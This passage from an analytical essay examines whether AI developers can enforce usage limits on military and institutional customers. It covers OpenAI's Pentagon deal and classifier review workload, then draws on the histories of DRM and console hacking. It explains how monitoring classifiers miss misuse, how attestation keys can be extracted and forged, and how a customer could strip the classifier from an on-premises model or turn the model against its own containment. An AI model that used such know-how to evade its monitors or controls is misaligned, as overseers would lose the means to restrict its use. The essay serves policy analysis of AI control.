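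High-stakes automated decisions leave a more visible trace. If the model receives 40,000 personal files in one night, each with an instruction to return a single score, a classifier that monitors the whole stream can detect that no one is reading the scores as they are produced. It cannot detect whether an official reads them the next morning before they affect anyone, and whether the contract allows the use may depend on that review.

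OpenAI's classifier is no better able to detect use in weapons than Claude was. A request to identify whether the vehicle in a photograph is a missile launcher doesn't show what system will receive the answer.

If the agreement bans use by intelligence agencies, that ban is the easiest term to enforce, because it depends on who has an account. But an agency without an account could ask another office to run its request.

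The cleared engineers are therefore more important than OpenAI's emphasis on architecture suggests. An engineer who helped a military command connect the model to its video feeds would know whether an officer checks the output, which a classifier can't detect from the prompts. But the engineer's job is to make the system work for the customer, and they can report only on projects where the customer wants help.

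### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose OpenAI's cleared staff do get to see whatever the classifiers flag. The amount they would have to read depends on the number of prompts per day and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent prompts that the classifiers flag by mistake. Multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms per day.

The numbers in this example are invented. The users send 200,000 prompts a day, and each reviewer needs six minutes per flag and can review flags for at most five hours a day.

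| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Hours of review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 200 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 2 | 1 |

If ten more prompts a day really do cross a red line and the classifier with the 0.1% rate catches seven of them, the four reviewers receive 207 flags a day, of which about one in thirty is real, and three violations are missed. OpenAI could reduce the reviewers' workload by making the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more violations. To catch more of them, it could make the classifier more sensitive and hire dozens more people with high-level clearances.

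Six minutes is also an optimistic estimate of how long a review would take. It may be enough to recognise a request for help with a nerve agent. But for the phone locations in Ohio, the reviewer would have to find out who the analyst is, where the table came from and what the unit is working on. That could take days of phone calls to people who don't have to answer.

The volume is realistic, at least for the Department as a whole. Warren quotes the Department's statement that more than 1.3 million employees generated "tens of millions of prompts" in five months. Thirty million would be about 200,000 a day. Traffic on the classified networks alone may be far smaller, which would help OpenAI. But the same employees had also set up hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. A single order to an agent can produce hundreds of requests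 that no human typed.

### Edge devices and weapons

OpenAI says that its cloud limit rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons "would require edge deployment". An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and a distant data centre, and a drone that must keep searching for targets without that link has to carry its software on board. OpenAI's models cannot fly such a drone if OpenAI never supplies one that runs on board.

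But a weapon can depend on a model that runs elsewhere. While its link works, a drone could send pictures to a model in the cloud and act on the model's output. A model could also draw up a list of targets before launch, and simpler software could then fly the drone. The D.C. Circuit's description of an autonomous weapon includes steps from identifying the target to launching the strike, and these steps can happen in different places.

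According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran for purposes that included "target identification". Claude was working inside classified software, and Kahn says it was not connected to anything that could fire. So the model helped choose targets without running on a weapon, and the people and procedures between its answer and the strike kept the system from being an autonomous weapon. If the Department replaced those people with a program, a model used this way could remain in the cloud and still comply with OpenAI's deployment rule.

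The Pentagon has already sought weapons that a language model could help steer. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build swarms of autonomous drones that obey spoken commands, after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. A language model could translate those commands, possibly on a server far from the drones.

The cloud limit does even less to prevent surveillance, because data centres are well suited to analysing the records of millions of people. Before the deal, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would ask for a contract excluding uses "unsuited to cloud deployments, such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons", as quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem, since its announcement cites cloud-only deployment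 when explaining why the Department cannot use the models for autonomous weapons, but not when explaining why it cannot use them for mass surveillance.

### What has come out since

The Intercept sued for the military's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, which it described in September 2026. One document, dated 27 February, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military organisations, including combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations). This confirms part of OpenAI's account. The government blacked out all of the document's "System Oversight" section. Any contract terms on who may see prompts or stop the system could well be in that section.

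The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that only OpenAI secured any oversight, because OpenAI's was the only agreement in the batch for classified networks, and the government had not yet released the equivalent papers for the other companies.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that another document, an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, contains a clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with the same number. OpenAI says that the clause comes from a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Department removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed to Biddle that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours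 later, after Biddle had contacted OpenAI. None of the released papers is marked as a draft, and the request for them had asked only for final versions.

OpenAI's denial may well be true, since drafts are sometimes misfiled. Either way, the clause shows what the Department wanted. If the model seldom refused requests, enforcement would shift from its training to the classifiers and reviewers around it, which depend much more on the Department's cooperation.

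The blogger thezvi anticipated much of this within days of the deal, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. The post argued that the contract's wording about lawful use hardly matters, because OpenAI's real protections are its safety stack, its choice of which model to deliver, and its ability to withdraw. It also argued that the two sides had in effect decided to trust each other, under terms the public might never see. Redactions have so far kept some of those terms from the public.

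### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI had already put a model on a classified government network under different conditions. In January 2025 it agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, for scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. The three laboratories look after the US nuclear arsenal. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network.

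*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), in a passage that van der Weij quotes, describes an OpenAI representative arriving with armed security and the model's weights in locked metal briefcases. The secure network was meant to let scientists use the model for weapons research. The guards and briefcases protected the weights from theft in transit. Once the weights are on Venado, the supercomputer, the laboratory runs the machine, so any limit OpenAI wants to enforce by software has to keep working on a computer the government owns.

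OpenAI's main safeguard at the laboratories was to have its researchers with clearances review proposed uses. Human review is better suited than a classifier to limiting what a model is used for, because a reviewer can ask a scientist what a project is for before it begins and decline it if the answer is poor. This works when a few laboratories have a manageable list of projects, and it relies on them to stick to the list. A department with more than a million AI users cannot have each new use reviewed this way.

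Cloud-only deployment is a term of one contract. OpenAI accepted it for the Department of War but had not insisted on it with Los Alamos, another part of the same government.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google amended its own contract in late April 2026 to allow Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Most public information about the contract's safeguards comes from a report in The Information that other outlets repeat. In the passage that PYMNTS quotes, both sides agree that the system is not meant for mass surveillance inside the US and "should not be used for" it. They agree on the same terms about autonomous weapons, including target selection, without suitable human control. That wording is a statement of shared views and sounds much weaker than a prohibition. According to 9to5Google, Google must also "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings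 and filters at the government's request" and cannot veto lawful operational decisions.

Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts Google's deal with the full discretion that OpenAI says it retains. This difference matters for enforcement. Even if Google runs the same kind of classifier as OpenAI, a customer that can ask for a higher threshold whenever the classifier interferes is restrained only as long as it chooses to be.

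Even less is known about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It accepted "all lawful purposes" in February. On 1 May the Department announced agreements for its classified networks with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that all eight agreements are "for lawful operational use". In July Warren asked Hegseth for the full terms and whether OpenAI's had changed since February.

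The one remedy OpenAI names for a breach is ending the contract, and the Department's access to other suppliers weakens it. If OpenAI caught the Department crossing a red line and ended the contract, the Department could turn to a competitor with looser terms. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models" on a classified network. Kahn points out that people who have built their work around one model would need much longer to adjust, so losing OpenAI's model would still disrupt the Department's work. How serious the loss would be depends on how far OpenAI's model is ahead of the others at the time.

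## Copy protection on video discs and streaming

AI developers have been putting models on machines that customers control for only a few years. Film studios have had a similar problem since the 1990s, when they began selling digital films to people who play them on their own equipment. The studios use digital rights management (DRM), meaning technical controls on what buyers can do with copyrighted works. They encrypt each film and license manufacturers to build players that decrypt it for viewing but do not allow copying.

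Encryption usually protects a message sent between two people who trust each other. In digital rights management (DRM), the person who receives the film is also the person the studio wants to stop from copying it. The buyer's device needs both the encrypted film and a key to play it, so a buyer who can inspect the device while it runs may be able to find the key. Manufacturers can hide the key well, but for as long as the format is on sale, it has to stay hidden from every owner who looks for it.

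The film also has to leave the player in viewable form. In July 2006, users of some licensed high-definition players for PCs found that the Print Screen key saved a perfect copy of any frame. The publishers fixed this, but no fix can stop someone from filming the screen. An AI developer has an advantage because customers need only a model's answers, and the weights can stay inside a hardware enclave while the model runs. A customer could train an imitation on the answers, but that is much more work than copying a file.

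### DVDs

The Content Scramble System (CSS), which film studios used to encrypt DVDs, was introduced around 1996. In October 1999, a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous programmers released DeCSS, a free program that decrypted DVDs on an ordinary PC. They had worked from a licensed software player that hid its key badly, so they needed skill but no equipment beyond a PC and a disc.

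The studios had no good way to fix CSS, the DVD scrambling system. Its keys were short, and cryptographers soon showed that they could break it without a leaked key. A stronger system would not have worked on the players people already owned. Programmers still maintain a free library for decrypting DVDs and released a new version in July 2026.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, uses CSS as its example of a system vulnerable to "break-once, break everywhere" attacks, in which what an attacker learns from one player can be used to break all the others. The alternative is a system in which breaking one device doesn't help the attacker break another.

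### Blu-ray and revocation in practice

The next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), protected both Blu-ray and its rival HD DVD from 2006. Its designers expected keys to leak from players and planned to revoke any that did. As Jin and Lotspiech (2007) explain, each device has its own set of secret device keys. To play a film, the device also needs the disc's media key. The disc carries many copies of this key, encrypted for the devices that are still allowed.

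Suppose there are three players, A, B and C. The first discs contain the media key in three locked copies, one for each player. Somebody publishes B's device keys, so the next discs contain copies only for A and C. Player B, and anyone using its keys, cannot open the new discs but can still open the old ones. (The real system arranges players in a tree, so that a disc doesn't need a separate copy for each of millions of devices.)

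From late 2006, members of an internet forum called Doom9 extracted keys from software players by examining the memory of their own PCs. At first they published keys to individual films. Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, reported that in February 2007 a member calling himself Arnezami extracted a more powerful key, which he said could decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then in existence. By April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007), people had unlocked more than 100 HD DVD films and well over 50 Blu-ray discs.

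AACS LA, which licenses the system, responded by expiring the keys of the affected software players and having the players' makers issue free updates with new keys. Stand-alone players were not affected, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007).

Revocation was slow, partly because cancelling the keys at once would have left law-abiding owners of the software unable to play new discs. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) adds that the publishers had to restructure their programs as well as change the keys, or attackers could have found the new keys the same way they found the old ones. The licence also gave player makers 90 days' notice before a revocation.

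The first discs to reject the leaked keys were due on 22 May 2007, about three months after the first player key appeared online. On 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released an update that could copy the new discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concludes that SlySoft had extracted a key from a different player and kept it in reserve until AACS LA had revoked all the others. AACS LA could identify the player, but the 90 days then began again. On 23 May someone posted a key for the new discs in the comments on Princeton's own blog.

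Later rounds had very uneven results.

| New keys on discs from | Defeated in public | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | None |
| 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 days |
| 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | None |
| About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About six and a half months |
| 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | About six months |

The two long gaps end when somebody announced success in public, so private copying may have started sooner.

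Sometimes the authority does better by not revoking a stolen key. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) describes an attacker who keeps a stolen player key secret and publishes only the keys to a few films each week. If the authority revokes the player key, the attacker has no more reason to hide it and publishes it, which unlocks every disc sold so far, whereas most of those discs stay locked if the authority does nothing. An attacker who understands this can publish film keys just slowly enough to avoid revocation.

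Revocation works only because customers want new discs. An AI developer can similarly refuse its next model to a customer that broke its terms, but it cannot revoke weights that the customer already holds in readable form.

### Ultra HD Blu-ray and Intel's enclave

When Ultra HD Blu-ray launched in 2015, the industry no longer trusted ordinary PC software to protect films, so the licence required hardware protection during playback. PowerDVD was the only software licensed to play these discs on PCs. Its maker, CyberLink, said the only suitable method available was SGX, a hardware enclave that Intel built into many of its processors.

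PowerDVD shipped without the disc keys. Its enclave sent an attestation report to CyberLink's server, which released the keys if the report passed. This is the closest DRM came to the arrangement between Alder and the hospital in the first section.

*SoK: SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, found that CyberLink's server accepted reports from machines with known, unrepaired flaws. The researchers took such a PC and used Foreshadow, a known attack on SGX, to extract the key that it used to sign its reports. They could then sign reports for software that was not running in an enclave, and the server sent them the disc keys. They played an Ultra HD disc on a computer without SGX support. With a key extracted this way, the hospital's technician could have removed the classifier and still sent Alder a valid signature on 7c3e.

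The attack required a vulnerable PC, which was easy to buy, and extensive expert work on PowerDVD's code. CyberLink could have demanded fully patched machines, but many customers would then have been unable to play their discs. Owners generally get SGX fixes through updates from their motherboard's maker. Van Schaik and colleagues studied six makers and six serious flaws, and found that updates took about 52 days after publication to cover half of the makers' products. Owners then often had to install the update by hand. For this reason, the researchers wrote on the study's website, *SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, that they expected CyberLink to keep trusting unpatched machines.

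An AI developer with a dozen institutional customers has an easier choice, because it can require them by contract to install updates promptly and withhold the key until their administrators do. The study advised CyberLink to divide users into small groups with different keys and revoke a group's key when copies appear, which is also simpler with few customers. But researchers have broken hardware enclaves many times, and a fully patched machine is safe only from the flaws its maker has fixed.

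The enclave did help for a time. According to the abstract of *Full AACSess*, a talk at the 37C3 conference (2023), almost nothing became public for years about the new system's weaknesses or even its algorithms, largely because of SGX. But pirated copies of Ultra HD discs were circulating by 2017, so some people evidently had methods they kept to themselves.

In the end Intel did more damage to the system than the attackers did. It removed SGX from its Core processors from the 11th generation onward, and it confirms that Ultra HD discs cannot play on those machines. CyberLink's *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies on my new Intel* advises customers to keep their older computers and to check that SGX will still work before they update Windows or Intel's drivers. Customers who wanted to keep a feature they had paid for therefore had a reason to put off updates, including security updates.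 CyberLink later withdrew the feature altogether. In April 2025, according to Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*, Intel also closed the service that checked attestation reports made with EPID, the method PowerDVD had used.

An AI licence that relies on a chip maker's enclave has the same weakness. If the chip maker drops the feature or closes its checking service, the developer must either cut off a customer that has done nothing wrong or relax the check.

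### Streaming and Widevine

A streaming service has more control than a disc publisher because the device must request a key each time somebody starts a film. The service can refuse a device as soon as it learns the device is compromised, while a disc publisher has to wait until new discs are pressed. A developer could control a model on a customer's premises in much the same way if the computer has a network link, but if the computer is air-gapped, the developer is in the same position as the disc publisher.

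Many streaming services use Google's Widevine, a DRM system built into Android, the Chrome browser and many televisions. Widevine sorts devices into three security levels by how much of the decryption and video processing happens in a trusted execution environment.

| Level | Decryption | Handling of the decrypted video |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Inside protected hardware | Inside protected hardware |
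| L2 | Inside protected hardware | Outside it |
| L3 | In ordinary software | In ordinary software |

Researchers have extracted keys from L3 more than once, which is unsurprising given what happened to software disc players. Services still support L3 because many laptops and cheap phones offer nothing better, but they usually limit the resolution. Netflix, for example, sends only standard definition to Android phones at L3 and requires L1 for high definition. A customer with an L3 device can still watch the film, and someone who breaks its protection gets only a low-resolution copy. Studios also write hardware requirements into their contracts with the services, especially for 4K films.

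CyberLink had to either play a film at full quality or not play it at all, but a streaming service can send lower-quality video to devices it trusts less. An AI developer could similarly supply a smaller or less capable model to customers with weak hardware protection. This would limit what the developer loses in a leak, but it would disappoint any of those customers that want the best model.

4K copies of streamed films are common on file-sharing sites, even though streaming services reserve the best picture for L1. A copier has to defeat only one device or service, and everyone else can then download the copy.

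### One copy serves everyone

Biddle and colleagues built their general argument on this fact. They use "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They assume that some users will always be able to get a widely sold work in copyable form, that users will copy what interests them, and that they have fast connections to each other. On these assumptions, copy protection has to withstand the most skilled buyer in the world, because that buyer can supply copies to the others.

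The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many customers there are. Suppose a film has two million buyers and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of publishing a copy. The studio should expect 20 leaks, and the chance of having none is about two in a billion. If an AI developer has 12 institutional customers and each has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%, even though each customer is a thousand times more likely to leak than a film buyer. These figures are invented, but they show why Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to goods sold to huge numbers of nearly anonymous people. They explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets, and thought sales to corporations were less at risk because corporations mostly try to obey the law.

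The argument applies in full, though, once readable weights are on the internet. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks someone had posted the weights for anyone to download, and Meta could not get them back. Fewer people can use a stolen copy of a very large model than a stolen film, because the model needs expensive servers, but those who can include companies and governments.

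A known customer has more to lose than a film buyer, because it could face a lawsuit and lose access to later models. The developer can also mark each customer's copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source, a technique that Biddle and colleagues call fingerprinting. They warn that someone with several differently marked copies may be able to combine them and damage the mark. An institution also does not control everyone who works for it. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy.

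The larger difference is that a military command or a hospital has little reason to give a model away, but may well want to keep using it after the licence ends, or without the classifier. Neither requires putting a second copy on the internet, so the developer would have no leaked copy to notice or trace by its fingerprint. DRM's record is therefore most informative about the risk of theft. For limits on use, it mainly shows how hard it is to keep a key from the owner of the machine.

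### What DRM achieved

DRM made copying inconvenient for ordinary people, who had to find the right program and keep it up to date as the keys changed. Biddle and colleagues wrote in 2002 that only determined or very price-conscious users would download a film they could rent for a few dollars. DVDs remained a commercial success for years after DeCSS. Biddle and colleagues also warn that stronger protection can drive buyers away, because an unprotected copy is more useful. For example, PowerDVD's customers needed SGX to play protected discs, but a pirated film plays on a computer without it.

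Even a short delay helps a studio, which earns much of a film's income soon after release. It may also help an AI developer, because a stolen model loses commercial value when better ones appear. But a six-month delay is much less reassuring if the developer is worried that someone will use the model to design a weapon.

The locks also gave the studios grounds to sue. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking a technical lock on a copyrighted work or distributing tools for breaking one. Even a weak lock has this protection. In 2000 a federal court in New York ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop publishing DeCSS on its website, and in 2009 another court blocked RealDVD, a program for saving DVDs to a hard drive. Legal action was less effective against pirates. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen, and when AACS LA sent legal notices to websites that had published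 one of its keys in 2007, angry users spread the key further.

The law worked best against companies that wanted to sell players openly. These companies needed a licence to decrypt the discs, and the studios could use the licence to dictate how the companies built their products. That is why CyberLink accepted the hardware requirement.

AI developers cannot count on the same help. The act protects locks on copyrighted works, and copyright may not cover model weights, because a training program, not a human author, produces them. The act also exempts authorized intelligence and information security work by US government agencies and their contractors. If a customer doing classified work removed the lock from a model, the developer might have only its contract to rely on.

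## Game consoles in their owners' hands

Film studios had to protect discs on players from many manufacturers and on ordinary PCs. A game console comes from one company, which chooses the processor, writes the system software and decides which programs may run. Console makers have spent decades defending their machines against owners who can open them and have years to find a way past the protections. The history of consoles is therefore the best public record of how long a company can control a device after selling it.

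Makers often sell consoles below cost and earn the money back on games. A presentation on the first Xbox at CHES (2002), a cryptography conference, mentions spending of $1,000 on games, or $200 on game services, over a console's life. According to slides from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Microsoft used a single security system to try to stop pirates, publishers who paid no royalties, hobbyists who wrote their own programs, and people who wanted a cheap PC for the free operating system Linux. Pirates could therefore use any hole that a hobbyist opened.

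### The shared design

When a modern console starts, its processor first runs the boot ROM, a small program written permanently into the chip at the factory. The boot ROM checks the maker's digital signature on the next program and starts that program only if the signature is valid. Each program then checks the one after it, up to the game itself. The console can check a signature without the secret key used to produce it, so the maker can keep that key at headquarters.

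In the earlier example of remote attestation, Alder's server checked the hospital's measurement to determine whether to release the key. A console runs its check itself, without a network connection, so this kind of check also works behind an air gap. But nobody outside finds out when an owner defeats it.

Many consoles also have secret keys that differ from unit to unit, so a key extracted from one doesn't unlock the rest. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, describes a line of Siemens industrial controllers without this protection. Every unit had the same secrets, so an attacker with the security chip from one controller could make altered software that the others would accept.

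Owners may also try to reinstall an old version of the system software that has a known flaw. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) compares four consoles and reports a hardware defence against this only in the Xbox 360. Some updates permanently burn out a fuse inside its processor, and the console then refuses older versions. An offline licence for an AI model needs a similar record that the machine's owner cannot reset.

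These defences often failed quickly. According to the same comparison, hackers broke the Wii in one month, the first Xbox in four and the Xbox 360 in twelve.

### PlayStation 3

The security of Sony's PlayStation 3 lasted four years. In December 2010, the hacking group fail0verflow announced that Sony had used the same secret number for every signature, although its signing method requires a new random number each time. This allowed the group to calculate several of Sony's signing keys from software that Sony had signed. The console could not distinguish a program signed with one of these keys from a genuine one.

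The group first needed a console on which it could already run some of its own code, so that it could read Sony's encrypted programs. The keys it obtained also worked on other people's consoles, regardless of the secrets stored in each one. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* called a repair almost impossible because the necessary overhaul would have made existing games unplayable.

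In August 2010, before hackers obtained the signing keys, a device appeared that let owners play copied games by breaking into one layer of the system software. It left the deeper layers intact, and Sony soon blocked it with an update. In Chaos Communication Congress' *Console Hacking 2010* (2010), a transcript of the group's talk, a speaker said the device defeated 20% of the security but allowed 100% of what Sony wanted to prevent. Similarly, a customer could escape a content limit without decrypting the AI model's weights, by breaking into the software that connects the model to its classifier.

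The group said it had acted because Sony removed Linux from the PlayStation 3. Owners could originally install it, but Sony dropped the feature from a new model in 2009 and then removed it from consoles people had already bought. Michael Steil, who also spoke at the session, argues in *Playstation 3 Hacking* that if Sony had kept Linux, the console would have been the first that nobody hacked. By his count, hackers needed 12 months from the day Sony closed the system, the same as for the Xbox 360.

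Steil conceded that correlation is not causation, and one console is weak evidence. Linux support would not have satisfied people who wanted the August device to play copied games. But Sony did give its most skilled customers a grievance by removing a feature they had paid for. A developer that tightens the limits on a model after delivery could give the customer's engineers a similar grievance.

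### Nintendo Switch

Nintendo built the Switch around a processor from Nvidia's Tegra line, which other companies also used. In April 2018, the security researcher Kate Temkin published a way to take over the console through a coding mistake in the chip's boot ROM. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reports that an attacker needed physical access to the console as it started, and could then run any program and read secrets stored in the chip. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* describes the bug as so obvious that several people had found it independently.

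Small corrections can be made to Nvidia's boot ROM in the factory, but not afterward. Temkin had warned Nvidia and Nintendo in advance, but neither could repair the roughly 15 million consoles that Nintendo had already shipped, a figure from HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*. Nintendo could only correct new units, which later went on sale. Manufacturers make the boot ROM permanent so that attackers cannot alter it, but MITRE points out that this also prevents the manufacturer from repairing it.

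Nintendo could still ban altered consoles from online play, as it had done with an earlier console, the 3DS, according to Packet Storm's *The Unpatchable Exploit That Makes Every Current Nintendo Switch Hackable*. It also had legal recourse, and a US court later sentenced Gary Bowser, a leader of the piracy group Team Xecuter, to 40 months in prison. GamesIndustry.biz's *Gary Bowser sentenced to over three years in prison over Switch hacks* gives an estimate of more than $65 million for the losses the group caused.

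A flaw in software that can be replaced is much less serious. In October 2026, Sammy Hajhamid, with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, published a jailbreak for the Switch 2, a hack that lets the device run software its maker has not approved. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that the hack relied on an app from Nintendo's shop and lasted only until the owner switched the console off. Nintendo appears to have withdrawn the app almost at once, and an update closed the flaw on 10 November, less than three weeks after publication. However, an owner who never connects the console to the internet can keep the flaw, and so can a customer with an air-gapped server.

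### Xbox One

Tony Chen began working on Xbox security at Microsoft in 2011. Chen (2019), in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, says that hackers had modified every earlier console to run pirated games, but that the Xbox One had survived for almost six years. (Chen made the same claim for Sony's PlayStation 4, which was too generous, because hackers had already published ways to run copied games on units with older software.)

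3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarizes the designers' assumptions, from a version of the talk that Chen gave the same month. The Xbox One's designers treated the owner as the attacker, whereas PC security usually protects the owner from outsiders. They trusted only the processor chip, whose parts are too small to modify cheaply. They assumed the owner could attach equipment to every pin of the chip and tamper with anything the chip read from disk or memory. A separate security processor therefore controls start-up, and each key is available only during the stage that needs it.

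The designers aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600. They did not try to stop attackers with the expensive tools that chip manufacturers use.

Microsoft also planned for its protections to be broken. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk by the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen, Microsoft protected each layer of system software separately and changed the keys between versions, so breaking one version didn't let a hacker decrypt the next. The exception was the boot ROM, which Microsoft could not replace.

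Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's security there in 2026, about 12 years after the console's release. The attack gives complete control of early Xbox One units and lets the attacker decrypt all their system software, and Microsoft cannot repair those units. It requires physical possession, custom equipment and great patience. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports between about 100,000 and several million restarts to prepare the attack, and describes the work as far beyond most development teams. The attack is limited to the original model, and Weston (2018), in *Hardening With Hardware*, mentions added protection against physical attacks in the later Xbox One X. Microsoft had stopped making the Xbox One years before the attack, so the company's control outlasted the period when the console earned most of its money.

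### What an attack costs, and for whom

Chen's $600 is a price per console, and it is a sensible target because an owner who wants free games will not pay more for an attack than the games are worth. The cost of finding the flaw matters less, because many owners can share it. Suppose a team spends $500,000 on research and sells a $20 part to 100,000 owners. Each attack then costs $25, including research. If each console needs $2,000 of skilled work, hardly any owner will bother, even if the research is free. Gaasedelen's attack probably has a similarly high cost per console, since TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* calls it impractical for widespread use.

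An attack that is too expensive for console owners may be cheap for an institution that pays for an AI model, because the institution needs to break only one machine. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company pays $3 million a year for a model on one server. If it paid $500,000 for the research and $2,000 for the work, it would spend $502,000 to avoid the next year's fee. A government that wants to remove a restriction during a war may not care about the price.

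Having few customers still helps the developer, as it does against leaks, because fewer people are looking for flaws. But finding flaws may be getting easier. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes people with little expertise using AI tools to take apart games and get around console restrictions. Hajhamid's work with Codex suggests the tools also help experts. A customer could even use the licensed model to look for flaws in the system that contains it, unless the model refuses.

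### Which advantages survive an air gap

Microsoft designed the Xbox One's processor with AMD to resist tampering by the console's owner, while Nintendo inherited a mistake from its supplier. Sony also had a custom processor but mishandled its signatures, so controlling the design helps only if the maker is careful. *A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) likewise attributes the success of modchips, the small circuits that hobbyists add to consoles, to errors in implementation and security design. Most AI developers are closer to Nintendo's position than to Microsoft's, because they buy general-purpose processors and have to accept the vendor's boot ROM.

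An AI deployment has an advantage over a console because it has to run fewer programs. A console has to accept thousands of games from outside studios, and the Switch 2 jailbreak began in a third-party program, an app for writing software. A hardware enclave for a model could accept only an inference server and its classifier. The customer can still run any software on the rest of the machine.

The Xbox One also had an official developer mode in which hobbyists could install their own programs. Commenters on Hacker News say that this mode, and the availability of Xbox games on PCs, removed most of the reason to hack the console. That is only forum opinion, but it fits Steil's argument. More recently, according to Barr, Sony's plan to stop making discs for new games by 2028 greatly boosted efforts to jailbreak the PlayStation 5. AI customers already have something like developer mode, since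 they can download other models and alter them freely. This will not satisfy a customer that wants the licensed model because it is better, or one whose intended use the contract forbids. The developer could offer a quick way to get permission for legitimate exceptions.

Online play gives console owners a continuing reason to comply, but an air gap removes that reason. An altered console risks a ban whenever it connects, and the Switch 2's licence terms let Nintendo disable modified units, according to Notebookcheck's *Switch 2*. New games also push owners to comply because they often require the latest system software, which fixes known flaws. But TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reports that hackers quickly got a game released that September running on jailbroken PlayStation 5s.

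The nearest equivalent for an air-gapped model is the next version, which the developer can withhold. But a console connects many times a year, while the customer may contact the developer only when it wants a new model. The developer then has to find out whether the customer kept to the terms. The developer can ask for an attestation report before delivery, though a customer that had broken its hardware as thoroughly as Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One could probably forge it.

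## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Console makers approve every program their machines run. In 2021 Nvidia tried a lighter kind of control on its graphics cards for PCs. Owners could still run any program, but a card that detected Ethereum mining would mine at about half speed. Because this limit targeted one use of a product people had already bought, it is a closer parallel to an AI usage policy than copy protection is.

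Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum paid new coins to people, called miners, whose computers won a guessing contest. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025) describes how each guess works. The computer combines the header of a block of transactions with a guessed number, reads a piece of a dataset of about four gigabytes, and mixes the two. It repeats the reading and mixing 64 times, then checks whether the result falls below a threshold. If it doesn't, the computer tries another number. Memory speed limits how quickly the computer can try numbers, and gaming cards have very fast memory.

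### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

In February 2021, a miner could earn about $15 a day with an RTX 3090, then Nvidia's top gaming card (Smith and Cutress, 2021, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*). Miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and gamers faced shortages and inflated prices.

Nvidia announced its response on 18 February. Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, a post on the company's blog, that the drivers for the forthcoming RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate, the number of guesses per second, by around 50%. A driver is the program through which an operating system uses a card. Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, and it introduced a separate line of cards for miners, called CMP, that cannot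 drive a display.

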